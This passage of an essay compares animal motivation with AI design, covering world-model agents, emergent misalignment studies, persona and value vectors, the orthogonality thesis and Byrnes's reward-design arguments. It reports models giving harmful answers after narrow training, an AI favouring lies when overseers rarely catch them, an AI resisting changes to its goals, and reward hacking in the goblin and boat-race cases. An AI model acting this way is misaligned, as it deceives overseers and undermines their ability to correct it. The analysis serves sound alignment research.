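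Balleine's rats seem to be partway through this transition. They act on the value they remember a food having rather than directly on their hunger, but they can learn that value only by eating the food while hungry. Sterelny's account can explain this mixture, though it is only a proposal about how preferences could have evolved.

In the simplest animals, evaluation and prediction may not be separate states. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, moves towards the salt concentration at which it has previously been fed and avoids one at which it has gone hungry. The worm could be storing a prediction that food is at a given concentration or a preference for that concentration, and both descriptions fit the behaviour. They would differ only if the worm could use the stored concentration for another purpose, or could stop valuing food while still expecting it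 there.

Without such evidence, calling the state an evaluation or a prediction may be no more informative than attributing beliefs to a doorstop. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that theorems that assign beliefs and desires to an agent based on its choices can sometimes find a world model and a set of desires to match even an agent that acts purely at random.

### Three claims about goals and models

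Arguments about whether evaluation depends on prediction often combine claims that need different evidence. One claim is that an animal's goals can change while its model stays fixed. This happens in rats when a lever for salt becomes attractive, and in ants when they switch from one feeder's vector to another's. The claim is narrower than the orthogonality thesis in AI, according to which almost any goal can accompany almost any level of intelligence. It doesn't apply to a jewel beetle whose courtship is only an innate policy, because the beetle has no model to stay fixed.

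Richens and colleagues proved that, for a particular class of environments and goals, competence at many goals requires a world model, and later theorems extend this result. An animal with little knowledge can still have many goals, but it will fail at most of them. The result is therefore compatible with goals and models changing independently, just as turning a thermostat's dial changes the target temperature without disturbing the thermometer.

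The remaining claim is that goals can be stated without a model. An observer can always do this by listing the states that count as good, as Virgo and colleagues do. An animal can also specify a goal without a model if it detects the goal directly, such as a taste of salt or a home vector of zero. But if the goal concerns something out of sight, such as the safety of young in a distant nest, the animal needs a model to connect the goal to anything it can sense. If that model changes, the situations that the animal treats as success may change too.

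## Where AI systems keep their goals and their knowledge

An AI agent searching for diamonds in a video game is also pursuing something out of sight, but engineers can decide where it stores its goal and where it stores its knowledge of the game. They can replace one part and test the others, which is much harder to do with a rat.

### Agents with separate parts

In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an agent made of separate modules. One module predicts what will happen, another scores the predicted states, and a third searches for actions that lead to good scores. Part of the scoring module never learns, so experience can't change what the agent ultimately seeks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes later predictive models in this style, which learn from video by predicting a compressed description of what comes next instead of every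 pixel.

Under Zhu's definitions, goals and knowledge can in principle be kept separate. A policy has to depend on the agent's task, but a world model does not, because an action's results do not normally depend on why the agent took it.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft. They first trained a large neural network on recordings of the game to predict video from earlier frames and the player's actions. They then added small networks, called heads, which read the large network's internal activity and a label for the current task. One head predicts reward, and another, the policy head, predicts the actions in the recordings. Finally, the agent practised in sequences generated by the large network. The reward head scored each sequence, a new head learned from the scores to estimate future reward,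 and the policy head learned to choose better actions. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning only from recordings.

To protect the predictions, Hafner and colleagues froze the large network during imagined practice, so improving the policy could not change what the network had learned. They also kept the task label from influencing the part of the network that predicts the game. Otherwise the agent might learn to predict a diamond just because its task was to find one.

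An engineer could give such an agent a new goal by replacing the reward head and keeping the predictive network. The value and policy heads would need retraining, because both contain the old goal, but this could happen in imagined play. Replacing the predictive network would be more disruptive, because the reward head detects diamonds from that network's internal activity and would no longer work with a network that represented them differently.

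Keeping goals and knowledge separate also takes some effort. When Hafner and colleagues added the reward and policy heads, they let the large network change too, and kept training it on video to preserve what it could already do. They report that also updating the network during the imagined practice would help slightly, but only if the video training continued.

### A model that serves one policy

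Even when an AI system keeps its goals and knowledge in separate parts, the contents of those parts can depend on each other. MuZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2020, plays Go, chess and shogi better than any human and also does very well at Atari video games. One of its networks predicts the next internal state and the reward after each action, and another estimates values and suggests actions. But the networks learn together, and the internal states only have to produce correct predictions of reward, value and the program's own choices, so they don't have to resemble the game.

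*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how useful such a model is for anything else. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total. The predictions were very accurate for short stretches of the agent's usual behaviour, but the errors grew for longer sequences and for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training gave very inaccurate reward predictions for the better policies the same agents learned later.

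When MuZero plans ahead, its policy normally guides which actions the search considers. Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the learned values at the end of each search with random play inside the model. The search then worked to some extent at balancing a pole but failed completely at landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The policy had been keeping the search among actions for which the model was accurate.

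He et al. never changed the reward. A new reward would probably cause more trouble, since it would require unfamiliar behaviour and might depend on things the internal states do not record.

Later work has refined this picture. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) confirmed that the model becomes less accurate over longer simulations, but found that planning corrects many of the errors. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a flaw in the training method itself, which affects models that predict several possible outcomes. Suppose a door leads to cheese worth 10 on 70 per cent of tries and otherwise to an empty room worth 0, so it is worth 7 on average. If a model predicts cheese with probability q, and training compares one random prediction with one real outcome at a time, the average penalty is, apart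 from a constant,

(10q − 7)² + 100q(1 − q)

The first term is the error in the average value, and the second is the variance of the model's predictions. The correct model, with q at 0.7, has a penalty of 21. A model that always predicts cheese has a penalty of 9, so training favours the wrong model.

Voelcker and colleagues remove the second term by estimating it from two or more predictions. MuZero avoids this problem because it always predicts a single outcome, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can still predict values correctly. But it might do so by predicting a state worth 7 that is neither cheese nor an empty room, which would be of little use to an agent that no longer wanted cheese.

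### Goals supplied after training

Some agents are trained without a reward. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes agents that learn from recorded sequences of events in one fixed environment. They can then pursue many different rewards without more learning or planning. Researchers call them behavioural foundation models.

Many of them use forward-backward representations, which extend the successor representation. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the central formula:

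m(s, a, s⁺) = F(s, a) · B(s⁺)

Here m is the successor representation's measure of expected visits, in this case to state s⁺ after action a in state s. F and B are short lists of numbers that the agent learns, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If R(s⁺) is the reward in each state, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = F(s, a) · z, where z = Σ R(s⁺) B(s⁺)

The list z is the agent's goal. In the maze with two doors, let B be (1, 0) for the cheese room and (0, 1) for the water room, and let F be (0.9, 0) for the left door and (0, 0.9) for the right. With cheese worth 10 and water worth 4, z is (10, 4), so the doors are again worth 9 and 3.6. Once the rat has eaten its fill of cheese, z becomes (0, 4), and the doors are worth 0 and 3.6.

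An ordinary successor representation is tied to one policy. In the full method, which *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) also uses, F depends on z, and the agent has a different policy for each z, so it gets a suitable policy for each new goal. The agent's weights (the adjustable numbers in its neural network) do not change when it receives a goal, so its knowledge cannot change either. This is the clearest computational separability among these designs. However, like the rat with a successor representation, the agent would still go to the wrong door if the halls swapped ends.

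The designs also differ in how well their agents pursue the goals they are given. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that biased value estimates can reduce such an agent to imitating its training data. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) used a simpler method, training agents to predict their next internal state. With a constraint to keep these states from all becoming alike, the agents did about as well on new rewards as those trained with the more complex methods.

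*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the forward-backward method to humanoid robots, which can then copy a movement or pursue a reward on request. Its training also uses recordings of human movement, which are not a reward but make some ways of moving more likely than others before anyone has chosen a goal. An agent with no explicit goal can therefore still have tendencies that affect how it will pursue one.

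### Plans without an explicit model

Agents built without a world model may still look ahead. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to play Sokoban from reward alone. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers could tell from the agent's internal activity which way it would push a box off each square, many moves ahead. When they changed this activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to take that route. It also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before it moved.

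This is good evidence of planning, but the plan already combines the goal with knowledge of the puzzle. It represents where the boxes will go if the agent carries out the plan, not where they could go if the agent had a different goal. Only a revaluation test could show whether the agent can use its knowledge for another purpose.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Language models have no separate part for goals. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. They then adjust the same weights using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and often reinforcement learning. Zhu points out that the text describes many events, actions and consequences, so a model can learn a good deal about the world by predicting it. Later training shapes the model's dispositions, such as whether it tends to be honest or to refuse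 dangerous requests.

Training on narrow material can change these dispositions in unexpected ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and even recommended wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports three similar cases, in which models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports material gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of questions on other subjects.

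A damaged model might also give bad answers because it has become less able to give good ones. To check this, Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured capability before and after. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

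(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 20 to 60 per cent is a shift of 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible rise. The table gives each model's average shift. Capability is the average score on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions, and coherence is the share of answers that made sense.

| Model | Average shift | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherence (points) |
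|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Four models became much worse behaved while their capability changed by less than two points. Control models, trained on the same questions with harmless answers, hardly shifted. These results are strong evidence that training can change a language model's dispositions without removing much of its knowledge. They are harder to interpret because Domingues and colleagues had to exclude incoherent answers, and so judged some models on fewer, possibly unrepresentative ones. They also trained each combination only once. The near-zero shift in Qwen3.8-27B may be due to its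 unusual architecture, which left the training method fewer weights to adjust.

The dispositions were harder to separate. Training on one subject changed behaviour on many, and the mix of changes varied. Domingues and colleagues gave every model a standard eight-question test that produces a single misalignment rate. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 in how much at least one behaviour had shifted.

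One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to predict many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones, and that narrow training changes which kind it imitates. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing certain patterns of activity throughout the narrow training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and the model's coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. Adding the same patterns to a model that had not had the narrow training made it misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activity before narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

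If this explanation is right, the disposition works partly by selecting from knowledge already stored in the model, much as an ant's motivation selects among stored vectors. But researchers still disagree about why the misalignment spreads. Domingues and colleagues list rival explanations based on the intentions implied by the training data and on the training process.

### Adding and subtracting traits

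Researchers can also change a disposition without training. They compare a model's average internal activity when it shows a trait with its average activity when it does not. The difference is a persona vector, which they can add to or subtract from the model's activity while it writes. Anthropic has found a similar vector, the "Assistant Axis", that is associated with helpful, professional behaviour.

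*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). Subtracting a vector while a model wrote reduced the trait to below 6 per cent in all three models. The text usually stayed coherent, but in one case coherence fell to 40 per cent. The paper did not test the models' knowledge under this method.

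The researchers did test the effect on knowledge for another method, preventative steering, which adds the vector while the model trains on examples of the trait and removes it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points as they made the vector stronger. Training on the examples alone produced hallucination in 89 to 100 per cent of answers, and the rate was still at least 70 per cent with the strongest vector.

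The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on harmful requests. In the largest model, the success rate of one set of these requests fell from 91.2 to 6.3 per cent. This welcome side effect may mostly have undone damage from the training examples. But in one model the sycophancy vector raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may not be reliable.

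A vector may also work differently in different models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some behaviours are ordinary traits in one model but tied to safety training in another, where the standard way of finding their vectors fails.

### Value signals inside language models

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to value in language models. They had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and found a direction in each model's internal activity that predicted how strongly it preferred each task. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, adding a vector along this direction to the model's activity on the text of one task, and subtracting it for the other, could move the chance of choosing the first task from about 1 to 99 per cent. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

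The vector seems to track preference as well as content. Harmless tasks normally scored higher on it than harmful ones, but the order reversed when Gilg and colleagues told the model to play an evil character. The vector also distinguished true statements from false ones, so it represents more than worth. Gilg and colleagues limited the steering strength by checking that the text stayed coherent, but coherent text does not establish that the model could do its chosen tasks as well as before.

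*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a signal in the model Qwen3-8B that resembles value in reinforcement learning, an estimate of whether the current approach will succeed. Raising the signal made the model more confident and less likely to change course on mathematics problems, and lowering it did the opposite. After the model was trained to prefer a word such as "grapefruit", the signal rose when it used that word. Asking such models to use their preferred word in computer code made them explain the code less, as if they had become surer of it. These experiments measured confidence and style, but not accuracy.

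Damage to a value signal can impair capability severely. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, identified units whose activity predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They switched off the 1 per cent that predicted this best in one layer and compared accuracy before and after:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2 | 37.0 |
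| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC (science reasoning) | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions (recall of facts) | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units left the mathematics score at 77.0 per cent. The result suggests that reasoning, unlike recall, depends on an estimate of success, although reasoning may just be easier to disrupt because it takes many steps. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the units they chose may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity for other reasons.

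The closest parallel to the rats' salt lever comes from Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They told a model that it was visiting two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and had it write a few sentences on each visit. They then had the model reprocess the finished text, and during the passages about one zone they added or subtracted a vector derived from descriptions of pleasant and distressing states. They turned the vector off before the model chose where to continue. The text was identical in all conditions, but the model kept a record of its earlier computations, and its choice shifted towards a zone paired with the positive vector and away from one paired with the negative vector. The effect was robust in five of seven models.

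Berg and Kaiser also tested whether the vector had damaged the models' memory by asking them to repeat an earlier passage word for word. Accuracy stayed high in most models as the vector became stronger, though it fell substantially in two. In those where it stayed high, a zone's worth could therefore change while the memory of its description stayed intact. This is good evidence of computational separability for one small piece of knowledge, but it does not test the models' wider abilities. The worth also seems to be attached to the zone rather than to the model's own visit, because the choice shifted about as much when the passages described a visit by a fictional woman called Maya.

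Berg and Kaiser traced the effect through the stages of OLMo-2-32B's training. It was nearly absent after pretraining, still small after training on example answers, and close to full strength after training on preferences. The vector hardly changed between stages. The model had learned to represent good and bad states while learning to predict text, and preference training then connected that representation to its choices.

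## What animals do and do not show about giving AI a chosen goal

The developers of a language model first give it knowledge and then try to shape its aims. If intelligence itself favoured some aims over others, the developers' choice of aims would be limited. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligence doesn't favour particular aims, and many people who worry about advanced AI build on his argument.

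### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

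Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is only about which agents are possible. It doesn't imply that people can install a goal of their choice. Bostrom notes in a footnote that installing a chosen goal in a superintelligence might not be easy, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part.

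The thesis also does not imply that a goal will stay the same as an agent becomes more capable. Bostrom argues separately that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. He lists exceptions here too. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or discard part of a goal that takes up memory and hardly ever matters.

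### What animals could show about each claim

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A jewel beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle shows that strong motivation doesn't require much knowledge, but the thesis isn't about strength of motivation. The beetle also covers only the case where intelligence is low. Agents that are equally intelligent but want different things would be better evidence for the thesis.

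In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who can make elaborate plans and correctly say what is honourable or just, but aren't motivated by honour or justice. This suggests that human-level intelligence can exist without some of the usual human motives. However, the example involves only a small difference in goals, and Byrnes bases it partly on knowing a couple of such people.

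Animals are also limited as evidence because evolution shaped their goals. Bostrom notes that even an evolved intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring. No known animal has a final goal as arbitrary as counting sand. For goals like that, the thesis rests on the argument that an agent can search for good plans to achieve any goal.

Animals provide some evidence that people can install a chosen goal. An experimenter can make a gosling follow a boot, or make a mouse seek food by shining light on its hunger neurons. But these methods work because goslings already have an evolved tendency to follow something, and mice an evolved drive to eat. When the Brelands trained pigs to put coins in a piggy bank, a task further from anything pigs naturally do, the pigs eventually went back to rooting.

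The evidence on whether goals stay fixed is weaker. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance change the relative strength of innate drives. Puberty comes while an animal is gaining competence, but evolution set its timing, so it doesn't show that competence changes goals. Bostrom's argument is also about agents that can foresee a change in their own goals and act to prevent it. Among animals, only humans clearly do this.

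### Byrnes's argument for inhuman aims

Byrnes uses the division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part to argue that a very capable AI could easily have aims unlike any human's. His first premise is that the innate steering part supplies reward to a general learner. Anatomical evidence supports this only roughly, since some innate circuits predict and some learned ones evaluate.

The next premise is that the learner's abilities don't determine the reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns board games. If it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it gets better at winning. If a programmer swaps the signs, the same learning method makes it better at losing. Byrnes also thinks that humans and squirrels have broadly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but that different innate rewards lead humans to seek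 status and squirrels to bury nuts.

He then argues that general intelligence requires only a few innate drives, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language. The example of sociopaths suggests that it does not require the drives behind sympathy, guilt or loyalty. Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance.

Byrnes's last premise is that developers will include whatever makes an AI capable and add rewards that are easy to write. Nobody knows in detail how the brain produces sympathy, and developers can build a capable system without finding out. He concludes that, by default, they will produce highly capable AI with no concern for human welfare.

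The argument about the learner and its reward gives good reason to think such an AI is possible. How likely such an AI is depends much more on the premise about developers, and animals provide no evidence about that premise.

The neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins accepts a similar division of the brain but draws a more reassuring conclusion. By Byrnes's account, Hawkins argues that a cortex has no goals of its own, so an artificial one would be no more dangerous than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only an artificial cortex. An AI that acts will also need something like a steering part, and its safety depends on what that part rewards. This reply seems right, because a world model that favors no goal is as useful for bad goals as for good ones.

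Arguing from the brain's cell types, Chen and Macosko also suggest that the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving AI the aims its designers intend, may come from specifying too little. Evolution produced a large set of opposing drives, while AI companies build a powerful learner and then add a reward based on human preferences. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected the signals that determine what a network learns. The essay points out that evolution could not rely on rewarding survival itself, because an animal would be dead by the time it learned from that signal. Evolution instead rewards intermediate things such as warmth, play and exploration.

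These three lines of support are not independent, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain, and the Asterisk essay mainly presents his theory. A larger set of drives also isn't necessarily safer. Humans have a very large set, and Chen and Macosko describe how processed sugar and addictive drugs exploit it.

### How an innate circuit could reward a learned concept

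Suppose a young scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, and feels ashamed. According to the Asterisk essay, an innate circuit produces much of this feeling, but that circuit does not represent scientists or professional respect. The cortex learned those concepts, so the genome could not have wired them to the circuit in advance. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in 2025) calls this a symbol grounding problem. A programmer who wanted to reward a brain-like AI for honesty would face the same problem, because its concept of honesty would be unlabeled somewhere in a huge learned network.

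However, an innate circuit can respond to simple signs of the thing that matters. Byrnes suggests that a gosling imprints on its mother this way. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother. This response trains a separate predictor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops for good, and the predictor's output rewards the gosling for staying close to that object.

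Suppose the gosling sees a boot, the detector's signal is 1, and each look closes half the gap between that signal and the predictor's output. Over three looks, the output rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. After training stops, what the gosling learns about boots cannot lower the output.

Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of such predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Most would keep learning throughout life. Each receives signals from many neurons in the learning part and learns to forecast one innate signal, such as goosebumps, crying or fear. Connections that improve the forecast strengthen, and the rest weaken. The forecast travels to the steering part along a route the genome can specify, so the steering part can respond to a learned concept without representing it.

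*Reward Function Design* (2025), also by Byrnes, uses fear of spiders to show why reward has to depend on these forecasts. Suppose an innate detector gives a reward of −1 whenever a large spider is in view. If nothing else affects reward, a person can avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. Now suppose a predictor has learned to forecast fear from the *belief* that a spider is nearby, and the steering part turns this forecast into a reward of −0.7. Closing their eyes then improves the reward only to −0.7, while leaving the room raises it to 0. This keeps working only if the steering part doesn't treat the absence of a visible spider as proof that the forecast was wrong.

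The same arrangement could explain why the salt lever suddenly attracted Robinson and Berridge's rats. A predictor could keep forecasting the taste of salt while the steering part changed its response to that forecast. Evaluation would then depend on a learned prediction but still be computationally separable from it.

Some evidence fits this theory. The Asterisk essay describes how dopamine neurons in songbirds respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song. This response is weaker when the bird sings to a mate than when it practises. So reward can depend on what an animal has learned and what it is doing. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that connect to different compartments of the mushroom body, which would suit a system of many separate predictors. But neither finding shows that Byrnes's predictors exist. He acknowledges that his whole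 framework may be wrong, and one of his arguments for it is that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts.

### What the predictors leave unsolved

A predictor learns whatever accompanies the innate signal, which may not be what the designer intended. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying, which in practice penalises getting caught. Suppose an AI gains 1 point for a successful lie and loses 10 for getting caught, and the overseer catches 5 per cent of lies. A lie then earns 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points on average. If honesty earns nothing, training favours lying. Better detection could reverse this, but a more capable AI would probably lie more skilfully, making its lies harder to detect.

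Byrnes calls this kind of failure outer misalignment, because the reward differs from what the designer intended. Inner misalignment occurs when an agent's learned values differ from its reward. His example is a person whose learned values lead them to refuse a highly addictive drug, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids, which amounts to changing their own reward.

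People's refusal of a pleasurable drug is the best evidence from any animal about what might happen to an installed goal as an agent becomes more capable. An agent may come to defend its learned values against the reward that produced them. But the example is less clear than Byrnes suggests. Value includes later reward, so someone who refuses the drug may correctly expect the harm to their health and friendships to outweigh the pleasure. Their values would then agree with their reward over a lifetime.

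Designers would also have to decide when the predictors should stop learning. If they keep learning, the AI's desires may come to fit every error in its reward. If they stop early, the desires may not apply sensibly to new concepts, and may depend on what the AI happened to encounter first, as with the gosling that imprinted on a boot. Byrnes has no solution to this.

Greater intelligence does not remove these problems. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), Byrnes says that an AI can understand what its designers intended without adopting it as a goal. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens reveal that they created humans and meant us to eat our children. We could believe them and still refuse to let them change us so that we wanted to. Similarly, an AI that aims to cure cancer has a reason to stop its programmer from giving it a different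 goal, so an error in its aims may become harder to fix as the AI becomes more capable.

Neuroscience might supply better rewards, but probably not soon. The Asterisk essay estimates that testing Byrnes's theory would take large brain-mapping projects and several years. It adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not be enough to steer a superintelligence.

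### Goblins and beer bottles

AI systems can exploit their rewards in ways that resemble an animal's response to a supernormal stimulus. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a recent case. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and the increase was even larger with GPT-5.4. Much of the increase came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". By these figures, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

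OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy language. The company compared answers to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. The reward responded to a superficial sign of playfulness, much as the beetle responds to shiny brown glass.

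The comparison is weaker in other respects. The beetle's response existed before bottles did, and the beetle did not learn to look for them, whereas GPT-5.4 came to produce the rewarded words because training changed it. Chen and Macosko's comparison with refined sugar is closer. People learned to make refined sugar, which satisfies an old drive without providing the nutrition that the drive normally secures. But a person eating sugar still has the drive, while a language model gets no reward for mentioning a goblin after training has ended.

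The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where OpenAI had rewarded it. As training continued, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI thinks it reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's own answers as training examples. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too, and the company had to add an instruction against it to its coding tool.

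This case shows that a small error in a reward can produce a lasting and widespread disposition, but not that the model wanted reward or had found a clever way to get it. An older example is closer to what Byrnes fears. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect power-ups because this scored more than winning the race.

### How current AI differs from animals

Language models and animals get their rewards from different sources. Natural selection tested animals' innate detectors against actual survival over many generations. Developers write a language model's rewards themselves or train another model to predict human preferences. A reader commenting on Byrnes's call for a field of reward design adds that companies also have one language model interpret a written specification and score another model's answers.

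This last method makes the symbol grounding problem much less serious. A language model has already learned from text what people mean by honesty, so it can apply the concept directly, which a hypothalamus can't do. But it may still miss a well-hidden lie, and the reward will include any odd preferences the model has.

An animal's drives also last throughout its life, while a language model's training usually ends before people use the model. A rat that suddenly needs salt can revalue a lever at once. A trained language model has no separate reward to change, so its developers must retrain it, add an instruction or intervene in its internal activity. However, a faulty reward can no longer change the model while people are using it. An AI that kept learning during use, as Byrnes expects brain-like systems to do, would lose this protection.

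The largest difference is that language models learn from human writing, whereas no animal gets its drives that way. Byrnes thinks that imitating this writing is why the models can often follow instructions in a common-sense way. The reader who mentioned written specifications also proposes that learning from text gives a model many potential behaviours, and that reinforcement learning selects among them. Any goals would then be only weakly implicit in the selected behaviour.

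If that is right, developers are choosing among mostly human patterns of behaviour instead of creating aims from scratch with an arbitrary reward. This makes completely alien aims less likely, but human writing includes much malice, and training on a narrow task can bring it out. The protection also depends on how a model acquires its abilities. Byrnes argues that his warning about AI that hides its real aims would apply equally to language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

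### The case that aims and abilities develop together

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) lists several researchers who would probably reject the clean division that Byrnes starts from. They include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains many specialised innate modules. Others think of evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives the cortex useful abilities from the start. If they are right, an animal may inherit its interests and its knowledge together, and there may be no single place in the brain where one could swap in a different reward.

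Byrnes's own examples also suggest that abilities depend on aims. The board-game program with reversed rewards becomes an expert at losing, which is a different skill from winning. He notes that MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always 0. Curiosity, which is itself a drive, may be necessary for intelligence to develop at all. Changing aims after training can also weaken some abilities. Chen and Macosko report that training language models on human preferences often lowers their scores on some tests of ability, even as people rate the models more useful and safer.

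Byrnes argues that an AI may need curiosity early in training, but once it has learned that information is useful, it will look for information as a means to whatever else it wants. A programmer could then probably turn off the original curiosity drive. Aims and abilities that developed together can therefore be separated later.

The objection doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because an agent whose skills and goal developed together is still a possible agent. It is a stronger objection to the idea that developers can build an intelligent system first and then give it any goal. The system's reward will have influenced what it explored and what it learned to predict, so it may be much less capable when it pursues something else. Training a system without a reward, or on a wide range of goals, should reduce this problem. But such a system still learns from particular data, and it will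 probably be better at goals that resemble what the data contain.
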